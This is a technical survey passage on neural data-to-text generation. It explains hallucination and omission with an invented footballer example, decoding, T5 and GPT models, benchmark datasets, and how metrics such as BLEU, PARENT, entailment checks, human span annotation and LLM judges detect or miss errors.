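# Language Models That Write Text from Data: Hallucination, Toxicity and the Effect of Instruction Alignment

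## How language models write text from tables and graphs

Data-to-text generation produces natural-language text that states the content of structured input, such as a table, a graph or a database record. It differs from translation and summarisation, which start from text, because its input is not mainly language. *Neural Methods for Data-to-text Generation* (Sharma, Gogineni and Ramakrishnan, 2024) counts tables, knowledge bases, time series and charts as inputs, but excludes photographs and video. It lists applications including weather forecasts, sports summaries, stock market comments, health care and video game dialogue. It also reports that Bloomberg News generates a third of its content with an in-house system called Cyborg, which turns financial reports into news stories within seconds.

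A table has rows and columns, like the box score of a basketball game. A record is a short list of one thing's attributes, such as a restaurant's name, price range and part of town. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, and each fact is a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object. A time series is one quantity measured over time, such as a country's daily infections. Time series are harder to write about than the rest because finding the peak or downturn that a reader cares about requires comparing several values.

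For most of the field's history, people wrote the rules for turning data into text by hand. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) describes the classic pipeline, in which separate modules select the content, order it, group it into sentences, find the words, choose between names and pronouns, and produce the finished text. Many such systems fill in templates. A template with a slot for a goal count prints the count in the data, which ensures that the number is accurate. However, the prose is stiff, and every new subject needs new templates. Neural systems instead learn from pairs of data and text. They write far more freely but don't guarantee that the text matches the data.

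### One footballer and five ways to describe him

Take an invented footballer, Marek Dolan, and three triples:

- (Marek Dolan, club, Eastmere Town)
- (Marek Dolan, goals, 12)
- (Eastmere Town, home ground, Quarry Lane)

The last triple describes the club rather than the player, so the triples form a very small graph. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (Harkous, Groves and Saffari, 2020) says that a good text should convey all the input data and nothing else. Of the five texts below, one meets this standard.

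| Text | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Marek Dolan, whose club is Eastmere Town, has 12 goals. Eastmere Town's home ground is Quarry Lane. | Faithful and complete |
| Marek Dolan, whose club is Eastmere Town, has 15 goals. Eastmere Town's home ground is Quarry Lane. | Contradiction |
| Young Marek Dolan, whose club is Eastmere Town, has 12 goals. Eastmere Town's home ground is Quarry Lane. | Unsupported addition |
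| Marek Dolan's club is Eastmere Town, whose home ground is Quarry Lane. | Omission (the goals) |
| Marek Dolan, a lazy disgrace to his club Eastmere Town, has 12 goals. Eastmere Town's home ground is Quarry Lane. | Toxic, and also an unsupported addition |

Faithfulness is the degree to which a text contains only what its input supports. Hallucination is content that the input does not support. It is either a contradiction, which conflicts with the input, or an unsupported addition, which the input neither supports nor refutes. Much of the literature calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a basketball table that gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. Reporting their record as 18–4 is an intrinsic hallucination. Reporting that they have won six of their last seven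 games is an extrinsic one, because the table doesn't include the order of earlier results.

An unsupported addition can be true. Dolan may well be 19, but his age is not in the triples, so a system that writes "young" has either guessed or used information from outside its input. For this reason, Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (to the source) from factuality (to the world). A faithful text can also be false, since it will repeat a wrong goal count from the database. Ji and colleagues note that tolerance for hallucination is very low in data-to-text work, lower than in open-ended conversation, where some invention may keep the user interested.

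It can be hard to decide whether a phrase is unsupported. Most people would write that Dolan "plays for" Eastmere Town. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) gives "plays for", where the graph has only the relation "club", as an example of text with more meaning than its graph. The distinction is valid, since a player out on loan has a club he is not playing for. But an annotator who accepts the phrase and one who marks it as unsupported will report different hallucination rates for the same system.

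An omission is a fact in the input that the text should have stated but did not. It is not a hallucination, so the fourth text in the table is still fully faithful. How serious an omission is depends on the task. If the instructions are to express every triple, each missing one is an error. But a writer working from a box score with hundreds of numbers has to leave most of them out, so what counts as an omission is a matter of judgement.

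Toxicity is rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning language, which researchers usually score with a trained classifier. Some toxic text is also hallucinated, but either problem can occur without the other. The insult to Dolan is both toxic and hallucinated, while "young" is a harmless hallucination. A faithful summary of a table of abusive messages could be toxic without containing any hallucination.

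### From a graph to a string

A language model takes in a string, so the graph has to become one first. This step is linearisation: writing a table or graph out as one line of text. For Dolan it might give

> Marek Dolan | club | Eastmere Town ; Marek Dolan | goals | 12 ; Eastmere Town | home ground | Quarry Lane

Researchers mostly replace the bars with special markers, one each for the subject, relation and object. Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, added these markers to their models' vocabulary. Priyanka and colleagues (2026) used the same scheme for all their systems, from a small fine-tuned model to GPT-5 mini. For a table, the string typically contains the page title and the chosen cells with their headers.

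The model then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Google's T5 has 32,000 tokens and OpenAI's GPT-2 has about 50,000. GPT-2 builds its tokens from bytes, so, as Harkous and colleagues point out, it can spell any input, which is useful when the data contains many proper names. "Eastmere" is unlikely to be a single token, but the model can write it in two or three pieces.

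### One token at a time

Given the input and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A decoding rule picks one, the token joins the text, and the computation runs again until the model produces an end marker. Hoyle, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Promoting Graph Awareness in Linearized Graph-to-Text Generation*, write the probability of a whole text $y$ of $N$ tokens, given the linearised input $x$, as a product:

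$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The input affects the text only through the probabilities in this product, such as the probability of "12" after "Marek Dolan has", and the product has no term for factual accuracy. Training raises the probability of the reference texts (the texts that a dataset pairs with its inputs), token by token. If those texts often mention ages that are not in the inputs, training also makes the model more likely to mention ages.

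The decoding rule determines how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "Marek Dolan has" the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "12", 0.04 to "15", 0.03 to "scored" and 0.03 to everything else. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "12" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "15" 4% of the time. These small risks add up over a text. If each of 20 tokens has a 2% chance of a bad draw, the chance of at least one bad draw is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about a third.

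There are ways to sample more carefully. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines the common ones. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold $p$. Neither is a fact filter. With the numbers above and $p = 0.95$, the set has to include "12", "15" and "scored" before it passes the threshold, so the wrong count stays in play. (This is a normal setting: *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports tests of nucleus sampling with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99.)

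The case for sampling comes from open-ended writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that decoding that always aims for high-probability text produces prose that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop, and it proposes nucleus sampling as a remedy. A one-sentence description of Dolan leaves much less room for repetition, and data-to-text researchers mostly use decoding methods that favour high-probability text. Priyanka and colleagues, for example, set the temperature of their prompted models to zero. Temperature is a number $T$ that rescales the model's raw scores $z_i$ before they become probabilities, $p_i \propto \exp(z_i / T)$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one, so a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

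Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because it picks the most probable token at each step. For example, a model might give probability 0.6 to opening with "Marek" and 0.4 to opening with "Eastmere", while the best continuation has probability 0.4 after "Marek" and 0.9 after "Eastmere". Greedy decoding picks "Marek" and ends with a text of probability 0.24, though one of probability 0.36 was available. Beam search reduces this problem by carrying several partial texts forward at once. Neither method helps when the model gives most of its probability to the wrong number, and greedy decoding then writes that number every time.

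Diffusion language models start from a row of masked positions and fill them in over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) compares them with token-by-token models on Wikipedia tables and reports that greater similarity to the reference text did not systematically bring greater faithfulness. Nearly all the evidence on hallucination in data-to-text generation, however, concerns models that write one token at a time.

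### T5 and the GPT family

These models come in two designs, both of which are transformers. In a transformer, each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of other positions, $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$, with weights that the network computes for each input. The two designs differ in which weights can be non-zero.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built T5 from an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. In the encoder, every token can draw on every other, so the model's internal representation of "Eastmere Town" in Dolan's first triple can reflect the home ground in the third. The decoder draws only on the encoder's result and the words it has written so far. In its first round of training (pre-training), T5 was given web text with 15% of the tokens removed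 and learned to supply the missing stretches. For every task, T5 takes text as input and produces text as output, with a short prefix to identify the task. Ribeiro and colleagues put "translate from Graph to Text:" in front of the graph.

T5 is normally fine-tuned to turn triples into prose, because it does not do this well with a prefix alone. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task, in this case thousands of pairs of linearised data and reference text.

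GPT models have only a decoder, and all it does is continue a string. Input and output sit in the same string, and each token can draw only on what stands before it. Raffel and colleagues call this a drawback for tasks with a separate input, since the model's representation of each part of the input is blind to the parts that follow. (By the time it writes about Dolan it can look back at all three triples, so the handicap is partial.) Harkous and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 this way. They joined each input and its text into one string, with one marker before the data and another before the text, and trained the model to minimise

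$$\ell = -\sum_{i \in \text{text}} \log P(s_i \mid s_0, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

where the $s_i$ are the tokens of the string. The sum covers only the text, so the model learns to write descriptions and gets no credit for predicting the data. They also gave every token an extra signal for its type (subject, relation and so on), which puts back a little of the structure that the string has lost.

GPT-3 made fine-tuning optional. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a model with 175 billion parameters and then tested it without changing its weights. In this method, called prompting, they put a description of the task into the input, either alone or with worked examples (typically 10 to 100), and let the model continue the text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the examples as a way of activating what the model learned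 in pre-training. For Dolan, a prompt might contain an instruction, three other players' triples with a good sentence for each, and then his own triples with the sentence left blank. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that results from a handful of examples had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models.

Prompting is now the usual way to use a large model for this task, and the details of the prompt still matter. When Priyanka and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the one-line prompt "Generate text from graph", the model often mistook the structural markers for names and wrote about "Entity H" and "Entity T". Given a triple that linked the footballer Abel Hernandez to Uruguay's national team by the relation "club", it wrote that Hernandez "is a club for" the team. A longer prompt that explained the markers and forbade lists and commentary eliminated these errors. That prompt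 also told the models that relations have no direction, which is odd because the researchers' own checklist counts a reversed relation, such as a book writing its author, as an error. For each input, they also added three worked examples similar to it. In their trials, scores rose with up to three examples and fell with more.

The version of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested was a base model, trained only to predict text. The models people prompt today have also had instruction alignment, which covers instruction tuning (fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions with good answers) and preference training (training towards answers that people or a grading model prefer). An aligned model has had one or both.

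### Six datasets

Most of the evidence rests on a few public collections of data with matching text. The sizes below are from Sharma and colleagues.

| Dataset | Input | Text | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | One to seven triples from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia | A few sentences, written by crowdworkers for the purpose | 27,731 pairs |
| E2E | A short record about a restaurant | A description, written by crowdworkers | 50,602 pairs |
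| DART | Triples from WebNLG, E2E and Wikipedia tables | One or more sentences, from mixed sources | 82,191 pairs |
| ToTTo | Highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table | One sentence, edited to match the cells | About 120,000 pairs |
| WikiBio | A Wikipedia infobox about a person | The opening paragraph of the article | 728,321 pairs |
| RotoWire | The statistics of an NBA basketball game | A game report, 337 words on average | 4,853 pairs |

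Osuji and colleagues reviewed 90 studies from 2017 to 2022, of which 24 used the WebNLG dataset, 24 used E2E, 15 used WikiBio and 14 used RotoWire. Crowdworkers wrote the WebNLG texts from the triples, but the WikiBio and RotoWire texts already existed, and their writers did not have to keep to the information in the table.

### What a string loses, and why it won anyway

Writing a set of triples as a string gives them an order that the set doesn't have. It also removes the explicit links between them. In the graph, Eastmere Town is one node with two connections, but in the string its name appears twice, and the model has to infer that both mentions refer to the same club. The problem is worse for large tables, because a cell can end up far from its column header unless the linearisation repeats the header each time. For a while, the natural remedy seemed to be a graph neural network, which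 takes the graph itself as input and passes information along the links between neighbouring nodes.

In 2020, models that read the data as plain strings overtook these designs. Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, fine-tuned T5 on such strings and compared it on WebNLG with the best system at the time, which used a graph network to plan the order of the facts and a second network to write them up. T5-Large scored 57.1 and the graph system 51.4 on BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with the reference texts from 0 to 100. The gap was much wider on test examples from subject categories absent from the training data, where T5-Large scored 52.8 and the graph system 36.7. Human raters judged that 90% of T5's texts on these examples conveyed the same information as the references, compared with 66% of the graph system's. On ToTTo, the largest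 T5 they tried scored 49.5 BLEU, compared with 44.0 for a transformer built from BERT, an earlier pre-trained model.

One of their examples suggests that T5's advantage came from its pretraining on web text. The input gave a christening date for the cruise ship AIDAstella. The graph system wrote that the ship "was inaugurated" on that day, while T5 wrote "was christened". A network that has learned English only from WebNLG's roughly 18,000 training pairs has seen few examples that could help it express a new relation.

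Size also helped. On the unfamiliar categories, T5-Small (60 million parameters) scored 38.8 and T5-Base (220 million) scored 49.4. None of this involved instruction alignment. The T5 that Google released had also trained on labelled tasks such as translation and summarisation, but versions without that training did just as well in Kale and Rastogi's first trials. Pre-training and scale alone therefore greatly improved data-to-text generation, and any estimate of what alignment contributed has to take that improvement as its baseline.

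The structure still mattered, however. Hoyle and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on WebNLG with the triples in their usual order, then tested it with the order shuffled. Although the facts were the same, BLEU fell from 62.6 to 54.0 on familiar categories and from 44.7 to 39.2 on unfamiliar ones. Reshuffling the triples throughout training recovered more than half the loss, raising the scores on shuffled input to 59.4 and 42.4.

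Ribeiro and colleagues went further and removed the graph structure entirely. They replaced the markers with neutral separators and shuffled all the names and relations together, so that nothing in the input showed which belonged with which. A small T5 trained and tested on this shuffled input scored 61.5 on WebNLG's familiar categories, against 63.4 with the order intact. Hoyle and colleagues found a larger drop from a milder disturbance, probably because their model was not trained on shuffled input.

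Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a model can write a correct text from shuffled input because it has seen the facts before. Given "Rome", "Italy" and "capital" in any order, there is only one sensible sentence to write. On another dataset, whose graphs represent the meaning of individual sentences, shuffling cut the score from 36.8 to 15.6. This fits the explanation because those graphs contain little common knowledge, though they are also more complex. The researchers' tests with false facts fit it too. From input in which the United States was part of California, the T5 trained on shuffled input wrote that California is part of the United States. The T5 trained on ordered triples reproduced that false fact, but when the researchers made the United States part of Amarillo, Texas, it too wrote the true version.

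Recall of this kind raises scores on a benchmark about Italy and Rome, but it doesn't help with Marek Dolan, whom no training text mentions. If the graph also included a second Eastmere Town player with 9 goals and all its contents were shuffled together, nothing in the shuffled input or the model's memory would show which of the two players has 12.

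## How errors are counted and how far the counts can be trusted

The BLEU scores that put T5 ahead of the graph networks measure how closely a text resembles a reference text. A text can resemble the reference without being faithful to the data, and vice versa. Yet BLEU is the field's standard measure, used in 80 of the 90 studies that Osuji and colleagues reviewed.

### BLEU and the wrong number

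BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the generated text's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, $c$ the length of the generated text and $r$ the length of the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor penalises texts that are shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference for Marek Dolan's triples is "Marek Dolan, whose club is Eastmere Town, has 12 goals. Eastmere Town's home ground is Quarry Lane." Changing 12 to 15 spoils one of the 17 words, two of the 16 two-word runs, three of the 15 three-word runs and four of the 14 four-word runs. The score is therefore $(\frac{16}{17} \cdot \frac{14}{16} \cdot \frac{12}{15} \cdot \frac{10}{14})^{1/4} = 0.83$, or 83 on the usual scale. Here is how that compares with some other texts, ignoring punctuation and treating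 "Town's" as one word:

| Text | Assessment | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The reference with "Young" in front | Unsupported addition | 94 |
| The reference with 15 goals | Contradiction | 83 |
| Marek Dolan has 12 goals. Dolan's club is Eastmere Town, whose home ground is Quarry Lane. | Faithful and complete | 47 |
| Marek Dolan's club is Eastmere Town, whose home ground is Quarry Lane. | Omission | 37 |

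The faithful rewording scores far below the sentence with the wrong goal count. Writing "twelve" for "12" would also score 83, the same as writing "15". In practice, researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, often with several references per input, which reduces the penalty for rewording. A wrong number still counts as only one word among many.

### PARENT: checking words against the table

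BLEU can also score an unsupported text above a supported one when the reference includes information that isn't in the data, as many references in WikiBio do. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, give the example of Michael Dahlquist, whose reference text calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, though his table doesn't mention the band. A text that put him in the Grateful Dead got a BLEU score of 0.79, while one that called him a drummer from Seattle, Washington, which the table supports, got 0.73.

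Their alternative, PARENT, compares the text with both the reference and the table. It needs an estimate $w(g)$ of how likely it is that the table supports a run of words $g$. In the simplest version, $w(g)$ is the share of the words in $g$ that appear anywhere in the table. Precision for runs of $n$ words is then

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g} \left[\Pr(g \in R) + \Pr(g \notin R)\, w(g)\right] \#_G(g)}{\sum_{g} \#_G(g)}$$

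where $g$ ranges over the runs in the generated text $G$, $\#_G(g)$ is how often $g$ occurs there, and $\Pr(g \in R)$ is the share of those occurrences that the reference $R$ matches. A run earns full credit if it is in the reference and $w(g)$ if it isn't. Recall against the reference works the other way round, asking how much of the reference the text covers, and weights each run by $w(g)$:

$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g \in R} \#_{G,R}(g)\, w(g)}{\sum_{g \in R} \#_R(g)\, w(g)}$$

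Here $\#_{G,R}(g)$ is the smaller of the counts of $g$ in the two texts. Because of the weights, a text loses little for leaving out Silkworm. For both quantities, PARENT takes the geometric mean over runs of one to four words. It also computes recall against the table, $E_r(T)$, which is the average share of each table value that appears in the text. The pieces combine as

$$E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\, E_r(T)^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{PARENT} = \frac{2 E_p E_r}{E_p + E_r}$$

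Researchers can tune $\lambda$ on human judgements or set $1-\lambda$ to the share of the table that the reference covers. In the Dahlquist example, PARENT correctly ranks the Seattle text (0.84) above the Grateful Dead text (0.76).

It still ranks the Marek Dolan texts in the wrong order. With the simple $w(g)$, and $\lambda = 0$ because the reference covers all three triples, the text with 15 goals scores 0.85 and the faithful rewording 0.61. The word "15" gets no credit, but "15 goals" gets half credit because "goals" is in the table. If the table also listed a teammate with 15 goals, "15" would get full credit, since the check doesn't consider which row a word comes from. An addition also gets full credit if it appears in the reference. Dhingra and colleagues argue that a system is unlikely to add the same extra words as the reference, which is plausible for "Silkworm" but less so for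 a common guess like "young".

In a test of PARENT, crowdworkers chose the better text in 8,800 pairs, covering 1,100 WikiBio tables. Across four quite different systems, PARENT's correlation with the workers' preferences was 0.91 and BLEU's was 0.55. Across 13 settings of a single neural system, the figures were 0.76 and 0.41. ROUGE, another overlap measure, had a correlation of −0.59 across those settings, so anyone tuning the system on ROUGE would have picked worse versions. For individual pairs, however, the best version of PARENT agreed with the worker only 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. PARENT can rank systems on this kind of data, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is wrong.

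### Entailment in two directions

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, did without the reference text altogether. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Dušek and Kasner turned each triple into a short sentence with a template and ran an existing inference model in both directions:

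- To find omissions, the generated text is the premise and each fact in turn is the hypothesis. A fact that doesn't follow from the text counts as omitted.
- To find hallucinations, all the facts together are the premise and the text is the hypothesis. If the text doesn't follow from the facts, it counts as hallucinated.

In the paper's example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and is in the riverside area, and the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gives a probability of 0.04 that the text entails "Blue Spice is a pub", so the test reports an omission. The location gets 0.97 and passes. The probability that the facts entail the text is only 0.11, so the test also reports a hallucination. For this second check, the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.72, although nothing in the facts rules out children. The test cannot separate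 contradictions from unsupported additions because it only checks whether entailment is the most probable of the three labels.

If the inference model makes no mistakes, the Dolan text without his goals fails only the omission check, and the text with "Young Marek Dolan" fails only the hallucination check. The single wrong number in the text with 15 goals counts as both an omission and a hallucination, because the text doesn't support 12 goals and the facts don't support 15.

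On the E2E restaurant data, the test's verdict on whether a text had any error matched that of a hand-written checking script in 93% of cases. On WebNLG, it matched crowdworkers' ratings in a little over 75%. But when Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 of the WebNLG disagreements, they judged the test correct in 42 of them. Crowdworkers had tended to mark down accurate texts for bad grammar. The test's mistakes came partly from clumsy templates and partly from ordinary paraphrase, such as "cheap" for a price under £20. The test is weaker on varied wording. Its accuracy was 98% on one neural system's restaurant descriptions and 70% on descriptions written by people. The omission check also makes sense only if the text is supposed to express every fact, so it can't be used for basketball reports.

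Other researchers have trained models for the same purpose. Harkous and colleagues built a classifier that matched their own labels for 480 pairs of data and text better than hand-written rules did. *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Data* (2025) presents a measure that needs no references and gives separate scores for what a text adds and what it leaves out.

### Marking errors by hand

All these measures need to be checked against a human standard. The most informative one is span annotation, in which people mark the exact words that are wrong and name the type of error. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three crowdworkers mark each computer-written basketball story, then merged the markings by majority. Annotating a 300-word story cost about $30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time.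 Their categories were incorrect number, incorrect name, incorrect word, context error (a phrase that misleads because of what surrounds it), not checkable, and other.

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, used a scheme closer to the distinction between contradictions and unsupported additions. Applied to Dolan, its main categories work like this:

| Category | Definition | Example |
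|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Conflicts with the data | "has 15 goals" |
| Not checkable | The data cannot settle it | "Young" |
| Misleading | True, but distorts or leaves out something important | "has at least one goal" |
| Other | A problem that fits no other category | |

Their scheme also has categories for incoherent and repetitive text, but none for omissions, because a missing fact leaves no words to mark. Kasner and colleagues recommend combining span annotation with another method to find omissions.

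Thomson and Reiter's annotators marked statements that were false in the world, whether or not the system's data covered them. If a system with no fixture list writes that the Phoenix Suns' next game is away to the Boston Celtics, and happens to be right, their protocol records no error. They argue that users care about whether a statement is true, and checking this is also easier for annotators who know basketball. By this standard, calling Dolan "young" is not an error if Dolan is 19, so the counts leave out true statements that the data doesn't support.

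The counts also depend on conventions about what counts as one error. If a text gives Lou Williams the 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, annotators could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told them to choose the reading with fewer errors. Even so, the three annotators reached no majority on 21 of the 418 errors.

Kasner and colleagues had more trouble getting reliable marks from crowdworkers. Only 50 of 230 passed the qualifying test. When the researchers checked 108 of the qualified workers' marks, they judged 45% to be correct. In 17 cases the worker had found a real problem but put it in the wrong category, and 31 marks were simply incorrect.

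Annotators sometimes disagree only about where an error begins and ends. If one marks "15" and another marks "15 goals", they have found the same mistake, but the usual overlap measure gives them an F1 score of only 0.4. The score combines the shares of each person's marked characters that the other also marked, here 100% and 25%. Such boundary differences make exact agreement on spans look worse than agreement on whole texts. In *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of hallucinations in answers that models wrote from supplied material, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of spans. Annotators also disagree about whether a text contains a hallucination at all. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), which covered translation and other tasks, they were split on this question for 29–32% of the items.

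### Kappa: agreement beyond chance

If most texts are fine, two raters will agree most of the time even if neither can spot an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *HalluVerse25* (2025) follows a common convention of calling values from 0.60 to 0.80 "substantial".

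A comparison by Priyanka and colleagues shows why the correction matters. They labelled texts that a fine-tuned T5 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large prompted model, wrote from the same 110 WebNLG graphs, and compared their labels with those of an LLM judge from DeepSeek. The labels matched on 97 of the 110 texts (88%) from each model.

For T5, the researchers found fault with 14 texts and the judge with 21. Raters flagging texts at random at those rates would agree on $\frac{14}{110} \cdot \frac{21}{110} + \frac{96}{110} \cdot \frac{89}{110} = 0.73$ of them, so kappa is $(0.88 - 0.73)/(1 - 0.73) = 0.56$. For Nemotron, the researchers found fault with 9 texts and the judge with 6, but only one text was on both lists. Chance agreement is 0.87 and kappa is 0.07. The judge was therefore moderately good for T5 and nearly useless for Nemotron, although it agreed with the researchers on 88% of texts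 for both models.

When raters give scores from 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats near misses leniently:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of texts to which one rater gave $i$ and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A disagreement between 5 and 1 counts 16 times as much as one between 5 and 4. Neither version of kappa suits span annotation, because it requires a fixed list of items to label, while annotators choose their own spans.

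### How well LLM judges match people

An LLM judge costs far less than human annotators. Kasner and colleagues estimated that annotating 1,000 texts costs about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. LLM judges are also among the best automatic measures available. *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of 100 WebNLG texts and 100 texts about newly collected triples with scores from 29 methods that need no reference text. The best correlation on WebNLG was 0.64, from the average of three LLM judges. On the new triples it was 0.73, from BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human ratings, with the best LLM judge just behind. Even a correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half the variation in the human ratings unexplained. BLEU, applied directly between the triples and the text, reached only 0.23 on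 WebNLG and 0.40 on the new triples.

One result from Huidrom and colleagues casts doubt on judging with familiar benchmarks. When they stripped the special characters from the triples, the averaged judges' correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.37 on WebNLG but stayed at 0.72 on the new data. They think the judges had almost certainly seen WebNLG in training, and that changing the format made it harder for them to recognise which input and output belonged together. If so, some of the judges' apparent skill on WebNLG came from having memorised it.

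Overall agreement also hides which errors a judge finds. Priyanka and colleagues used two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and asked each whether every fact had support in the graph, whether names and values were right, and whether relations were right. They checked coverage separately, one triple at a time. Against the human labels for the 220 texts, the results were:

| Error | Found by people | DeepSeek | GLM |
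|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions and altered names or values | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Texts with an omission | 12 | 11 | 10 |

People also found twelve unsupported additions, and the judges flagged only one of them, even though the question asked directly about unsupported facts and gave an example. On the full test set, the judges did catch some additions of one kind, loosely reworded relations such as "plays for" instead of "club". Based on these results, a judge would very likely catch Dolan's 15 goals and his missing goal count, but would probably miss "young".

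The judges also raised false alarms. Of the 21 T5 texts that DeepSeek faulted for faithfulness, people agreed about 11; for GLM, they agreed about 11 of 14. These numbers are small and may make the judges look more accurate than they were. One researcher did the labelling, and a second settled disputes after seeing the judges' explanations. Any error that both the first researcher and the judges missed would have gone undetected.

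Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) show in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* how much depends on the choice of judge. They scored texts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and refined the judge's prompt on 540 hand-scored texts. They then scored another 108 by hand to check whether the judge's scores still matched theirs.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning texts | Weighted kappa, 108 held-out texts |
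|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 |

They had tuned the prompt with DeepSeek as the judge, and on the new texts DeepSeek's agreement fell more than any other judge's, which suggests that the prompt was overfit to the tuning sample.

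The study tested whether models write less faithfully from false data than from true data. With Kimi as the judge, false data lowered the average score by 0.049 points. With DeepSeek judging the same texts, the drop was 0.177, more than three times as large. Telling DeepSeek whether the data were true, false or fictional raised its scores by 0.148 on average and reduced its agreement with people. Telling Kimi the same thing changed its scores by 0.050, which was within the variation between repeated runs.

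However, Kimi scored texts higher than people did, by 0.35 points when the data were true and 0.16 when they were false. The difference of 0.19 is about four times the effect that Kimi measured, so Kochelka and colleagues treat the effect as small and hard to separate from the judge's bias. A judge that overscores all texts equally still ranks systems correctly, but if it overscores more under one experimental condition, it can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

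Asking LLMs to mark spans gives a similar picture. Kasner and colleagues gave six models the guidelines their crowdworkers had used, much as Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) gave human and LLM evaluators the same instructions in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*. On fresh weather, phone and football data, the strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The researchers also checked a sample of the models' marks, including some from a propaganda-detection task, and judged 49.5% correct, close to the crowdworkers' 45%. Some of the false marks were for trivial matters such as rounded numbers, while others came from misreading the data, such as a claim that it had no wind speeds when it did. Agreement with crowdworkers is therefore a weak test on this task, and an LLM that passes it still needs checking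 against experts.

### What each measure can miss

A score or error rate covers only the errors that its measure can detect.

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| BLEU | Wrong numbers and names, and short additions. It also marks down faithful rewording. |
| PARENT | Single wrong words, values taken from the wrong row, and additions that the reference shares |
| Two-way entailment | The difference between a contradiction and an unsupported addition. It also raises false alarms over unusual wording. |
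| Human span annotation | Omissions, and true additions if annotators check against the world instead of the data |
| LLM judge | Most unsupported additions, and any difference between systems or conditions that is smaller than the judge's own bias |

A low hallucination rate from an LLM judge is therefore good evidence that a system rarely contradicts its data, but it is weak evidence that the system adds no information missing from the data.

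## Errors in early neural systems and in the data that trained them

Between 2017 and early 2023, researchers who checked the output of neural data-to-text systems by hand found many errors. Flaws in the training data caused some of them. The error rates do not apply to the models people use in 2026, but they are the baseline for judging how far later models improved.

### Basketball reports

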